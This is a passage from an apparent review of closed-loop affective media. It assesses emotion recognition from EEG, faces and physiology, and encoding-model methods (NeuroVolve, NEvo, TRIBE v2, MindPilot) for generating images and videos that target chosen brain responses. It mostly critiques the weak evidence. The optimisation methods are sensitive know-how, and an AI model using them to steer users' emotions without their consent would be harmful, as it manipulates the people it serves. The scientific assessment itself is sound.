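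SEED's designers assigned an emotion to each clip, whereas DEAP's viewers rated their own feelings. Every viewer of a SEED clip gets the same label, so a model that can identify the clip from someone's EEG can predict the label without detecting what that person felt. Testing on new people does not remove this shortcut if they watch the same clips.

Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published models for memorization of the video clips that viewers watched. They used two EEG datasets, SEED and the larger FACED. A simple classifier using the models' internal representations identified the clip six to fifteen times as often as chance. The models' scores fell by 2 to 44 percentage points when both the people and the clips were new. On SEED, the two models they could assess each lost about 12 points.

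The figures for distinguishing positive from negative clips in FACED are discouraging. Xu and Plataniotis also retrained each model on shuffled labels, which contain no information about emotion, to measure the score the testing procedure produces by itself.

| Balanced accuracy on new people, from Xu and Plataniotis | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
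| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

On new people and new clips, two of the three models did about as well as they did after training on nonsense. The third, MSHCL, did almost 16 points better. Even that test was easier than one with entirely new clips, because an earlier stage of training had included every clip and only the final classifier had not been trained on the test clips.

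This is the relevant test for a loop with a generator, because the generator keeps producing clips that nobody has seen or labelled. A loop that selects from a library can collect viewers' responses to every item in advance.

### From the laboratory to the sofa

A viewer's state is harder to read at home, where movement, poor lighting and badly fitted sensors interfere with measurement and changes in the signal have more possible causes. In an experiment, a jump in heart rate after a frightening clip probably has something to do with the clip, but at home the viewer may have just climbed the stairs.

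The share of a detector's alarms that are right can fall sharply outside the laboratory, even if the sensor works just as well. Suppose a detector catches 90% of stressful minutes and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones. In an experiment that makes people stressed half the time, 90% of its alarms are right. At home, the same person might be stressed for 50 minutes out of 1,000. The detector would flag 45 of those minutes and 95 of the 950 calm ones, so only 32% of its alarms would be right. A system that played soothing music at every alarm would mostly play it when the viewer was already calm.

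Home equipment also tends to be simpler. In *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification*, Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara (2026) adapted Ehrlich's music loop, replacing its 14 EEG channels with two on the forehead. They estimated emotion using a theory that links pleasant and unpleasant feelings to differences in activity between the left and right front of the brain. Twenty-two people tried to make themselves feel happy or sad for 30 seconds at a time while the system turned their EEG into music.

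The software updated its estimate every half second, but the estimate did not distinguish happy attempts from sad ones. The instruction and the time elapsed accounted for 0.40% of its variation. A frequently updated estimate may therefore contain almost no information about what it is supposed to measure. Nobody asked the participants during each attempt whether they had managed to feel the emotion, so the experiment cannot show exactly what failed.

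### Do faces reveal feelings?

Face-reading software needs only a camera, and companies have sold it for years as a way to detect emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known challenge to this idea. It reviewed evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But it also found that expressions of the same emotion vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and that people often scowl for reasons other than anger, such as concentration.

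Two of the criteria in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* matter most for a closed loop. *Reliability* means that angry people usually scowl, and a sensor that lacks it misses anger. *Specificity* means that people who aren't angry rarely scowl, and a sensor that lacks it detects anger that isn't there. The meaning of an expression can also differ between cultures. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the paper, Trobriand Islanders read the supposed face of fear as a sign that someone intended to attack.

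In the same journal issue, the psychologists Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied that six emotions are too few. They argued that people express more than 20, using the voice and body as well as the face, and that large statistical models could map them. If they are right, a poor result for six facial expressions is weak evidence about how well a system would work if it combined several signals with knowledge of the situation.

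The dispute then moved to how strongly emotions and facial expressions are linked. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that recorded both. The average effect size for an emotion occurring with its full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they counted partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

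*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. It also objects that the analysis left out studies that followed the same person through several emotions.

Both sides can be right about the correlation of 0.30, which is substantial for a psychological effect but poor for a measuring instrument. In a simple linear prediction, knowing the intensity of someone's expression would reduce the typical error in guessing the intensity of their feeling by only about 5%. The objection about omitted studies matters more here, because a closed-loop system follows one person over time and can learn how that person's expressions relate to their feelings. If the correlation within individuals is much stronger,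 the pooled figure understates how well a camera system calibrated to one viewer could read that viewer's feelings.

Some of the disagreement also comes from mixing up different questions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate how people produce expressions, how well others infer the underlying feelings, and how others react to the expressions themselves. Much research has used posed faces, which do not show what the person felt. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* finds that studies of spontaneous expressions largely support universal patterns and that cultural differences appear mainly in posed ones. This finding counts against part of Barrett's case, although a universal expression can still have several causes.

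### What recent face studies add

Face-reading software is most likely to work when videos provoke strong feelings. After excluding ten participants with unusable recordings, Choi and colleagues compared the software's scores for 148 people with those people's ratings of their own feelings. The association was strong for joy and weak or absent for sadness, and for anxiety it differed between men and women. Women also smiled more than men at the joyful clips but reported about the same amount of joy. A closed-loop system that compared viewers by their smiles would have overestimated the women's enjoyment relative to the men's.

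The software also misread faces during the neutral clips. Participants reported a little joy and almost no negative emotion, but it scored their faces as more negative than positive. A controller relying on such scores could easily treat a viewer's resting face as a negative reaction.

Smiles are also the easiest expression for software to recognise. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a test in which the commercial program AFFDEX detected 91% of happy expressions, 35% of sad ones and 1% of fearful ones. These figures measure only how well the program recognised expressions, not whether people felt the emotions they showed.

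Milder material seems to produce fewer facial reactions that a camera can detect. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, 40 people rated how pleasant they found a set of images, and none of the facial measures robustly tracked their ratings. Much of what people watch is probably closer to these images than to a clip chosen to make them laugh or cry.

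Some evidence supports a more detailed mapping between facial expressions and emotions. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 people describing times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Nine of the emotions had a facial pattern distinct from all the others, such as raised cheeks and closed eyes for sexual desire. Five, including admiration, had no particular facial action. The participants chose the few seconds in which they thought they had been most expressive, a step that would not be possible in a live system.

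### Arousal, valence and attention

Skin conductance and pulse track arousal better than valence or specific emotions. Skin conductance is the more direct measure of arousal, while heart rate is harder to interpret because it can briefly slow when something catches a person's attention. *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements* (2026) describes facial, heart, skin and brain signals as effective predictors of whether people like an advertisement, but sensitive to surrounding noise and differences between individuals. An absolute threshold is therefore a poor choice, and a change from the viewer's own baseline is more useful.

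The advantage for arousal doesn't extend to EEG, where models struggled with both scales when tested on people they hadn't been trained on. Voices show arousal fairly directly, since excited people tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch, but anger and delight can both have this effect, and the speaker's words help to tell them apart. Someone watching a film alone may say nothing, so voice is mainly useful to systems that hold conversations.

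Eye-tracking studies have to separate what the viewer feels from the emotion the content expresses. In *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025), a model predicted how pleasant viewers judged an actor's expressed emotion to be, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its inputs included the emotion the actor intended to express, and a simpler program given only that emotion also did well. Gaze contributed more to predicting what viewers themselves felt, which was harder to predict.

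A closed-loop system always has a record of what it has just shown, so its sensor is useful only as far as it improves on guessing the viewer's state from that content. Accuracy figures rarely measure this improvement separately.

Attention and workload are easier to test than emotion because the experimenter can control them. A researcher can tell a listener which of two voices to follow, or make a task harder, and then check the model's output against the instruction or the difficulty level. However, *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that testing attention decoders on parts of recordings used in training inflated their accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points, while reusing the same stories in new recordings added at most 2 points. Reusing stories probably had little effect because knowing a story does not reveal which voice the listener was following.

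Drowsiness detection can also be tested separately on known and unknown wearers. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) evaluates its method on drivers whose earlier data it has and, in a separate test, on new drivers. A system that passes only the first test may still be useful in a car with one regular driver.

None of these measures shows whether someone likes what they are watching, since people also pay close attention to accidents and insults. Gaze doesn't guarantee attention either, because a viewer can look at the screen while thinking about something else. App logs can record with almost perfect accuracy that someone watched for 43 seconds, but they don't explain why the person kept watching.

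### Sensors people already own

Most smartwatches measure pulse, and some, such as Google's Pixel Watch 2, also measure skin conductance. Apple put a pulse sensor in its AirPods Pro 3 earbuds in 2025. Headbands such as Muse record EEG at home. Meta's Quest Pro headset tracks the eyes and face, and Apple's Vision Pro tracks the eyes for navigation. Smart glasses such as the Ray-Ban Meta have microphones and a camera, but the camera faces away from the wearer. Phones have a microphone and a camera that faces the user.

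Apps cannot always use the sensors in a device. Apple lets apps read heart-rate records if the user agrees, and a watch app can get frequent live readings by running a workout session. On the Vision Pro, apps receive the user's selections but not gaze data. Meta's Quest Pro gives apps estimates of gaze direction and facial movement if the user permits it, but not the images from the tracking cameras. Many iPhones give apps live data on the user's facial movements once the user allows camera access.

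Giving an app camera access can reveal more than people expect, because software can also estimate a pulse from the video. The European Union bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

### Which corrections the signals can support

A system can use skips and replays within seconds to find something the viewer will keep watching, but not to change the viewer's mood. It can also respond quickly to eye-tracking data when it only needs to know where someone is looking, for example to make an overlooked object more visible. Pupil size is a riskier measure of workload because it also changes with the brightness of the content. A system rewarded for smaller pupils could succeed by brightening the picture instead of reducing the viewer's workload.

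Skin conductance and pulse suit slower corrections to arousal, over perhaps a minute or more, when the viewer is sitting still and the system knows their baseline. A camera could measure the pulse in steady light. Voice could support similar adjustments during a conversation. EEG is most plausibly useful for slow adjustments to attention, workload or drowsiness, after calibration with the wearer.

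A comedy generator might use a camera to track a viewer's smiles and adjust its material, provided it compares those smiles only with the same viewer's at other times. The evidence does not support using facial expressions to correct sadness or fear. It also does not yet support using a consumer EEG headset to steer a new wearer's emotions with newly generated clips, no matter how often the headset updates its estimate of those emotions.

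## Images and videos designed to drive chosen brain responses

Reading a feeling from a brain signal is hard. Researchers have had more success predicting the signal from what a person sees or hears. A program that makes such predictions is called an *encoding model*. Given a photograph of a face, it might predict a strong response in the fusiform face area, a patch of the brain that responds more to faces than to other things. A researcher can use the model to search for pictures that should produce a chosen response, then test them on people in a brain scanner.

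### Fit, search and test

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used a simple version of the method. They fitted their model to fMRI recordings of people watching two hours of film clips. They ran the same clips through Inception V3, an existing network that recognises objects in photographs, and took about 78,000 numbers from its layers for each frame. A regression then estimated how much each number contributes to the activity of each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue. For a new image *x*, the model predicts

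response = *w* · *f*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the network's list of numbers and *w* is the list of weights for the target region.

The search begins with a plain grey image. Software calculates how each small change would alter the predicted response, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats this 2,500 times. Images optimised for the fusiform face area develop recognisable parts of faces.

To test the images, Shinkle and Lescroart scanned two people while they looked at images made for each of five brain regions. In both people, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them, though the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other. Images based on the average of four people's models also worked in four different people, with statistically significant results in three regions. The study compared these images only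 with images made for other regions. A face region should respond more to a picture full of eyes than to a picture of a street, so the results do not show that a generated face activates the region more than a photograph of a face does.

Searching for the images with the highest predicted responses also favours images whose responses the model overestimates. Suppose a model's predictions correlate with real responses at 0.3 across ordinary photographs, and both follow a bell curve. If a researcher picks the 65 photographs with the highest predictions out of 72,000, those predictions will average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The real responses will average only 0.3 × 3.4, or about 1 standard deviation above their mean, because the photographs were chosen partly for the model's errors. A weak model can therefore help researchers pick effective pictures, but its predictions will overstate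 how effective they are.

A generator can push the model's prediction higher than any photograph would. The 0.3 describes how well the model does on photographs, so it may not hold for such images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) generated images to maximise the predictions of a large encoding model from Meta. The model predicted about four times as much activity in the face area for their optimised image as for a portrait photograph. They regard such images as adversarial, meaning the images exploit quirks of the network. They did not scan anyone, so it is unknown how a real face area would respond.

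### From monkeys to people

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, tested the method in macaques with electrodes in V4, a middle stage of the visual system. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, the three monkeys saw 640 grey-scale pictures of objects as well as synthetic patterns. The team had modelled each recording site using AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and designed some of the patterns to drive a single site as strongly as possible. The patterns could control the sites as a group and, to some extent, independently.

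With electrodes, researchers can also search for effective images without an encoding model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026), macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the firing rate at one chosen site served as the image's score. An optimiser used the scores to propose the next batch, so the animal's own responses steered the generator in a fast closed loop. A system called MindPilot uses EEG to attempt a similar search in people. EEG is fast enough for this, but fMRI is too slow to be practical.

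In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made small changes to existing images rather than making new ones. They recorded from about ten sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They fitted a model to the recordings overnight and showed the macaque the altered images the next day. The changes were nearly invisible to people. One site fired 54 to 294 times a second for the original images and averaged 514 for the altered ones.

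The team also tried to produce chosen patterns of activity across several sites. The average shift toward the target was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change on a comparable scale. The measured shifts were smaller than the model predicted, but it generally predicted correctly which patterns would be easier to produce. Preliminary attempts to lower activity had weaker effects.

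The model also predicted that each image would need its own alteration, because the effect of a change depends on the image underneath. To imitate natural viewing, the team showed eight crops of a scene in quick succession, as if the monkey's gaze were moving around it. Viewers normally choose where to look, so a practical system would probably have to track their gaze and prepare a separate alteration for each place they might look.

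### Group and personal models

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) extended work on targeted images to human fMRI. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They built an encoding model for each person and averaged the eight models to get a group model. They then ranked 72,000 photographs with the group model and generated images with BigGAN, an older image generator.

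Six new people viewed images selected or generated for three brain regions, which respond to faces, bodies and written words respectively. In all three regions, images with the highest predicted responses drove more activity than images with average predicted responses, whether they were photographs or generated images. The effect tended to be larger in participants whose responses the model predicted more accurately.

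The team then fitted a personal model to each participant's scans, as a weighted mix of the eight existing models. Each participant provided only about 2% as much data as each person in the original dataset. In a second session, participants saw face images generated for them, images generated for other participants and images from the group model.

| Face region, from early to late in processing | Personal images minus group images | Personal images minus other people's |
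|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| Fusiform face area 1 (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| Fusiform face area 2 | 0.076 | 0.112, significant |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.214, significant | 0.179, significant |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.122 | 0.134, significant |

These figures are for generated images and are in standardised units of activity. "Significant" means significant after correction for multiple tests. Personalising the images made almost no difference in the region they targeted, but produced gains in later face regions. Photographs chosen with the personal model produced no significant gain over the group's photographs in any of the five regions.

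The second session was a slow closed loop, because what each person saw depended on their responses in the first. Most other studies in people are open-loop for the viewer, because a model's predictions guide the search for images and the viewer sees only the finished ones.

### How NeuroVolve makes an image

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, presents a more flexible search. The search works on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image's content, before the pixels are generated.

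A pretrained network converts a starting photograph, such as a picture of a cat, into 16 lists of 768 numbers. An encoding model uses these 12,288 numbers to predict the response of each voxel in the target region. The software calculates how changing each number would affect the average prediction, adjusts all of them slightly, and repeats this several hundred times. A diffusion model then turns the adjusted numbers into a picture. When the target is the face area, human faces replace the cat. Earlier methods had to run calculations back through the image generator at every step, which took much more computing time.

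The target can involve two regions. To raise both, NeuroVolve maximises

½(*a* + *b*) − ½|*a* − *b*|

where *a* and *b* are the predicted responses. This works out as the smaller of the two, so the search always concentrates on whichever region lags behind. To raise *a* and lower *b*, it replaces *b* with −*b*. Raising the face region and a scene region together produced faces in front of buildings, while raising the face region and lowering the scene region produced faces on plain backgrounds.

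An embedding with a high predicted response might not produce a picture that also has a high predicted response. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the finished pictures with a second encoding model, which used a different image network and played no part in the search. This guards against quirks of the first network, but both models were trained on scans of the same eight people, so they may share some errors.

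The team also generated images for each of those eight people, starting from the same 1,000 photographs. In all six regions they examined, one person's best images resembled each other more than they resembled anyone else's. For the face area, people with similar favourite photographs, according to the second model, also got similar generated images (a correlation of 0.80). The relationship was weak for the scene and word regions. These results suggest the search can pick up personal differences, but the team did not scan anyone looking at their own personalised images.

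### The amygdala experiment

The scanner test used a group model and a harder target, the amygdala. This small structure deep in the brain is involved in emotion and in conditions such as anxiety and depression. Chen and colleagues prepared five sets of 65 images:

- photographs with the highest predicted amygdala response;
- photographs with the lowest;
- neutral photographs, with predictions closest to the average;
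- images generated from the neutral photographs to raise the response;
- images generated from the neutral photographs to lower it.

The group model averaged predictions from the eight people in the original dataset. For each generated image, the team took the earliest version that reached 95% of the largest predicted change, because later versions tended to look alike. They made five pictures from that version and kept the one with the most extreme prediction.

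Seven new people took part, and the team excluded one who moved too much. The other six saw all 325 images twice, for two seconds each, and pressed a button when an image repeated.

| Amygdala response | *p*, adjusted for multiple comparisons |
|---|---|
| High photographs above neutral | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Generated high images above neutral | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low photographs below neutral | 0.002 |
| Generated low images below neutral | 0.088 |
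| Generated high images compared with high photographs | 0.870 |
| Generated low images compared with low photographs | 0.741 |

The generated high images clearly raised the response, but they did no better than the best photographs (*p* = 0.870), though an experiment of this size could have missed a small difference. The generated low images had a lower average response than the neutral photographs, but this difference could be chance. The low photographs produced a significantly lower response than the neutral ones, but this doesn't show that they work better than the generated low images, because a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two low sets.

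The very small *p* values may suggest more certainty about people than the experiment supports. Chen and colleagues averaged each image's response over the six participants, then compared one set of 65 images with another. This shows that the effect was consistent across images, but not how much it varies between people, and a few strong responders could account for much of the average. Even if all six people had responded in the predicted direction, a simple two-sided test that counted people instead of images could not have given a *p* value below 0.031. The images also came in blocks of 14 from the same set, so neighbouring images may not have been fully independent tests.

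### What a more active amygdala means

The pictures that raised amygdala activity mostly showed people with strong expressions, often open-mouthed smiles. The pictures meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles but no people. A more active amygdala therefore does not mean that the viewer is afraid. Chen and colleagues report the participants' brain responses but not their feelings.

Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, note that earlier experiments linked the amygdala to several things, including reward, threat, pleasantness and emotional intensity. They fitted encoding models to scans of 20 people watching a full-length film. The models' predictions correlated with amygdala activity at only about 0.05, compared with about 0.22 in early visual areas. Jang and Kragel also generated images for the amygdala and its parts, but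 tested them only in the models. A system could lower amygdala activity by removing people from an image, which might not calm an anxious viewer.

The images in the NeuroVolve experiment also affected much of the rest of the brain. Chen and colleagues compared responses to generated images and natural photographs across 378 regions. The broad patterns were similar, but responses to the high generated images and high photographs differed in 78 regions, and responses to the two low sets differed in 84. Both sets of generated images activated some visual areas more strongly than the photographs did, perhaps because of their bright colours and textures. Two images can therefore have the same effect on a target region but different effects elsewhere.

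### Searching for videos with NEvo

Video gives a generator more ways to influence the brain than still images do, because some regions respond mainly to movement or to people interacting. In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) search for videos by using an evolutionary algorithm to change a generator's text prompt. The algorithm keeps the best candidates, recombines them and makes random changes.

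A prompt consists of one choice from each of several categories, such as subject, lighting, mood and camera movement. The search has two stages. The first finds a good still image:

1. The software assembles 20 random prompts, and an image generator makes a picture from each.
2. An encoding model predicts how strongly each picture would activate the target region.
3. The prompts with the top 30% of scores, six out of 20, become parents.
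4. New prompts combine the opening choices of one parent with the remaining choices of another. The software also redraws individual choices at random, with a 20% chance for each.
5. The parents and their offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats until the model has scored 400 pictures.

The second stage keeps the best picture as the first frame and searches in the same way over prompts for movement, rhythm and events. A video generator turns each prompt into a two-second clip, and the model scores 200 of them. Finding the picture first saves time, because making a video takes longer than making a still. For the face area, the two-stage search also gave higher predicted responses than searching over videos directly. For MT, a region that responds to motion, the advantage was too small to be sure of.

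The predicted responses to the best clips matched or exceeded those for strong examples from a large library of real videos. Clips for the face area showed faces, and clips for a region involved in social perception showed interactions. When the search started from a picture of two stacked plasticine discs, the discs in the clips for the social region developed face-like features and coordinated movements.

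All of these gains are predictions from an encoding model. Tang and colleagues did not show the clips to people in a scanner. The same model guided the search and scored the results, so any errors in the model that the search exploited would also have raised the final scores. The clips are good candidates for an experiment, but their effect on viewers is unknown.

### TRIBE v2 and predictions without a scan

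Fitting an encoding model usually takes hours of scanning, which a video platform could not ask of its users. TRIBE v2, the Meta model that Bladon and Bent used, can make predictions for people who were not in its training data. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1,100 hours of fMRI from 720 people for *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. They trained the model on about 450 hours from 25 of these people and tested it on the other 695.

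TRIBE v2 takes video, sound and a transcript, or whichever of these is available. Three existing AI models convert them into numbers, and another network combines the numbers over 100-second windows. For each second, it predicts activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 voxels in deeper structures. Training sometimes left out whose brain the network was predicting, so it learned to estimate a typical response.

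On the best-quality test recordings, the predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation for the median individual's scan. One person's scan is a poor guide to the average because it contains a lot of noise and personal variation, so the comparison doesn't show that the model measures people's brain responses better than a scanner does. The model predicts a particular viewer's responses better after some adjustment to that person, for which the team used at most an hour of scans.

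Without that adjustment, TRIBE v2 gives the same prediction for every viewer. A company could use it to screen videos before release, but the results would not be personalised or change with a viewer's reactions. The model also treats the brain as a passive observer and does not account for what a person is trying to do.

The model's predictions can be useful on unfamiliar material. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested it on charts from an earlier experiment on how people read graphs. The model correctly predicted which of two chart types would produce more activity in 11 of the 14 regions of the brain's surface where the earlier experiment had found a difference. Guessing would get about seven right. The test did not assess whether the predicted differences were the right size, and some were close to zero.

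### Do predicted brain responses predict replays?

If predicted brain responses could show which moments viewers would enjoy, a company could optimise videos without waiting for anyone to watch them. Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested a version of this idea in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, using YouTube's "most replayed" graphs, which show the parts of a video that viewers return to. They call the model TRIBE and cite the paper on its first version, but the weights they name are those of TRIBE v2.

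Sahu and Pandey ran the first minute of each of 48 videos through the model and reduced its output to one number per second, the overall strength of the predicted response across the brain's surface. Replays often cluster around introductions, and predicted responses may also change steadily over a clip, so replays and predicted responses could be correlated for reasons unrelated to particular moments. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed these broad trends before comparing the two curves.

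The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness had a similar correlation, at 0.040. Separate tests of visual, auditory and other brain regions also found no reliable correlation. The replay graphs were fairly consistent internally, so noise in them is unlikely to explain the result.

Sahu and Pandey then trained a program to predict replays from the detailed pattern of predicted brain activity, testing it each time on a video it had not seen. The correlation rose to 0.47, but a program that used only the average replay graph of the other videos, without the brain predictions, also reached 0.47. The trained program had learned the typical shape of a replay graph. With a stricter correction for that shape, its correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched the wrong video's graph as well as the right one's.

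Earlier research found that viewers' brain activity becomes more similar during content that audiences prefer. TRIBE v2's published weights cannot simulate differences between people, so Sahu and Pandey built separate models for four people and calculated how similar their predicted responses were at each moment. This similarity did not predict replays either, with a correlation of −0.04.

The experiment used too few videos (48) to rule out a weak correlation of 0.1. All the videos were already popular, and people replay moments for many reasons, including having missed what someone said. The analysis also left out the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure whose measured activity has helped to predict what sells. d'Ascoli and colleagues model that structure, but their predictions are much less accurate for deep regions than for the brain's surface. None of the videos had been optimised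 to raise a brain response, so the experiment cannot show whether optimised videos would get more replays. For a platform that already records clicks and watch time, a brain model would be useful only if it provided information that those records lack.

### Generated images against the best photographs

Experiments by Gu et al. and Chen et al. compared people's brain responses to generated images with their responses to photographs selected using an encoding model.

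| Target region | Model used | Generated images compared with the best photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area 1 | Group | No significant difference |
| Fusiform face area 1 | Personal | No significant difference |
| Extrastriate body area | Group | No significant difference |
| Visual word form area 1 | Group | Photographs higher |
| Amygdala | Group | No significant difference |

Generated images did not produce higher responses than the best photographs in any region they targeted, but they did in some other regions, including the anterior temporal face area in both sessions of Gu's experiment. Gu and colleagues suggest that the generated faces may have drawn more attention because they were unfamiliar. Some also did not look entirely natural, which could explain part of the difference.

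The photographs were hard for the generated images to beat. In the amygdala experiment, the team chose the best 65 out of 72,000 photographs, while every generated image started from a neutral photograph and stopped short of its highest predicted response. BigGAN was also at a disadvantage in the word region because it could not write readable text. Newer generators can, which might remove that disadvantage. A large photograph library would still be hard to beat for faces, bodies and other common subjects, because it already contains many good examples.

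Generating images is more likely to help when the photo library has nothing suitable. Few photographs may raise activity in one brain region while lowering it in another, and a generator could create such images. It could also alter the scene a person is already watching, as Gaziv and colleagues did with monkeys. These advantages are still predictions for people. Today, a designer who wants to raise amygdala activity could expect about the same result from using an encoding model to choose existing photographs as from generating new images.

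## Laboratory loops tested on people

Most people in the scanner experiments saw finished images, and nothing they did during a session changed what came next. A few research groups have built loops that run while the person watches or listens. In some, the software is designed to change the person's state. In others, the person tries to change the content by altering their own brain activity, which is a form of neurofeedback. Success in this second kind of loop doesn't necessarily mean that the content affected the person. For example, someone could make the music happier by remembering a wedding, even if the music had no effect on them.

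### How MindPilot searches for an image

In *MindPilot* (2026), Li, Xie and colleagues describe a system that generates pictures to bring a person's EEG closer to a chosen pattern. Its task is to find

*u*\* = argmax sim(*f*(*g*(*u*)), *y*_target)

Here *u* is an image and *g*(*u*) is the EEG it evokes, a grid of voltages by electrode and time. The function *f* turns that EEG into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The list *y*_target contains the same features for the target EEG, such as the response to a particular photograph. Sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. "Argmax" means that *u*\* is the image with the highest similarity.

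The features can be semantic or spectral. For semantic features, *f* is a network trained to align EEG with the output of CLIP, a model that represents image content as lists of numbers. Spectral features are the EEG's power at each frequency.

The difficulty lies in *g*. Software can't calculate how a small change to an image would alter a real brain's response, as it can with an encoding model, so MindPilot has to learn from trial and error. One iteration has four steps:

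1. *Show images.* The person sees a batch of pictures, ten random ones at first, while the headset records.
2. *Score the responses.* The software extracts the features of each response and calculates their similarity to the target.
3. *Update the surrogate model.* The surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested image as a weighted sum of the scores so far. The weights depend on how closely the new image resembles each earlier one.
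4. *Generate the next images.* The software picks parents from the batch, favouring high scorers, and blends their CLIP numbers. It then nudges the result in the direction that the surrogate predicts will score better, and a diffusion model turns the numbers into a picture. The next batch also includes the parents and some unused photographs, which help the search escape from a dead end.

Suppose the target is the response to a photograph of a husky. If a wolf scores 0.7, a cat 0.5 and a teapot 0.2, the surrogate will predict high scores for wolf-like images and low scores for kitchenware. The next batch might contain a cross between the wolf and the cat. A single misleading EEG reading has a limited effect because the surrogate also uses the scores of similar pictures.

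### Simulated brains

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on networks that predict EEG from images, rather than on people. They had trained these networks on recordings from ten people in a public dataset. For the network they used most, the average correlation between predicted and real EEG was 0.16, which is close to the limit of about 0.18 that a perfect model would have reached given the noise in the recordings.

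In these simulations, the semantic similarity between response and target averaged 0.60 for random images, 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. The last figure slightly overstates the system's performance, because the best of several steps will usually beat the first even if the search isn't improving. A separate test addressed this problem by comparing three ways of guiding the generator over ten rounds.

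| Guidance in the simulation | Similarity of EEG features to the target | Similarity of image content to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (random images) | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Simulated EEG | 0.546 | 0.707 |
| The target image itself | 0.544 | 0.784 |

Feedback from simulated EEG clearly helped. In the last two rows, both methods came equally close to the target EEG, but the images guided by EEG looked less like the target image. Different pictures can evoke similar EEG, so a system may reach its EEG target with the wrong picture.

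Li and colleagues' feature extractor also identified images much more accurately when trained and tested on synthetic EEG than on real recordings. The simulations therefore show that the search algorithm works if the signal is good.

### Ten people

The human experiments had ten participants, with an average age of 21, and two tasks.

In the emotion task, a participant looked at each picture for two seconds and rated the feeling it evoked from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The system chose pictures to raise the ratings, and the mean rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. It used only the ratings as feedback, although it is meant to use EEG.

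The increase shows that the software could learn which pictures people rate as pleasant, but it is weaker evidence that anyone became happier. The starting pool of 127 images came mainly from collections that psychologists use to evoke emotions, which include unpleasant scenes. Replacing these with pleasant ones would raise the average rating even if no participant's mood changed. Li and colleagues did not report a separate measure of mood before and after.

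In the matching task, the system used EEG to choose images. The participant studied a target photograph for a minute, then saw a series of images for five seconds each and rated each one's similarity to the target. The system did not use these ratings, so they could serve as a check. The ratings rose over the ten steps, but Li and colleagues describe the performance as moderate and attribute this to the limits of EEG and the gap between simulated and real brains.

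Li and colleagues also report that similarity scores computed from EEG correlated with the participants' ratings. That analysis excluded four of the ten participants because of poor recordings. They give no numerical threshold for "poor", so readers cannot check whether others would have excluded the same four. The average ratings over time include all ten.

To keep up with the experiment, the software also skipped the usual step of removing signals from eye movements and facial muscles. If a picture made people look around or frown, those signals could have changed its score.

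Neither task had a condition in which people saw images chosen without feedback. The random-image condition in the table above comes from the simulations. In the matching task, ratings might have drifted upwards because participants expected the pictures to improve, or because they remembered the target less accurately after a few minutes. A random series shown to the same people would have measured that drift.

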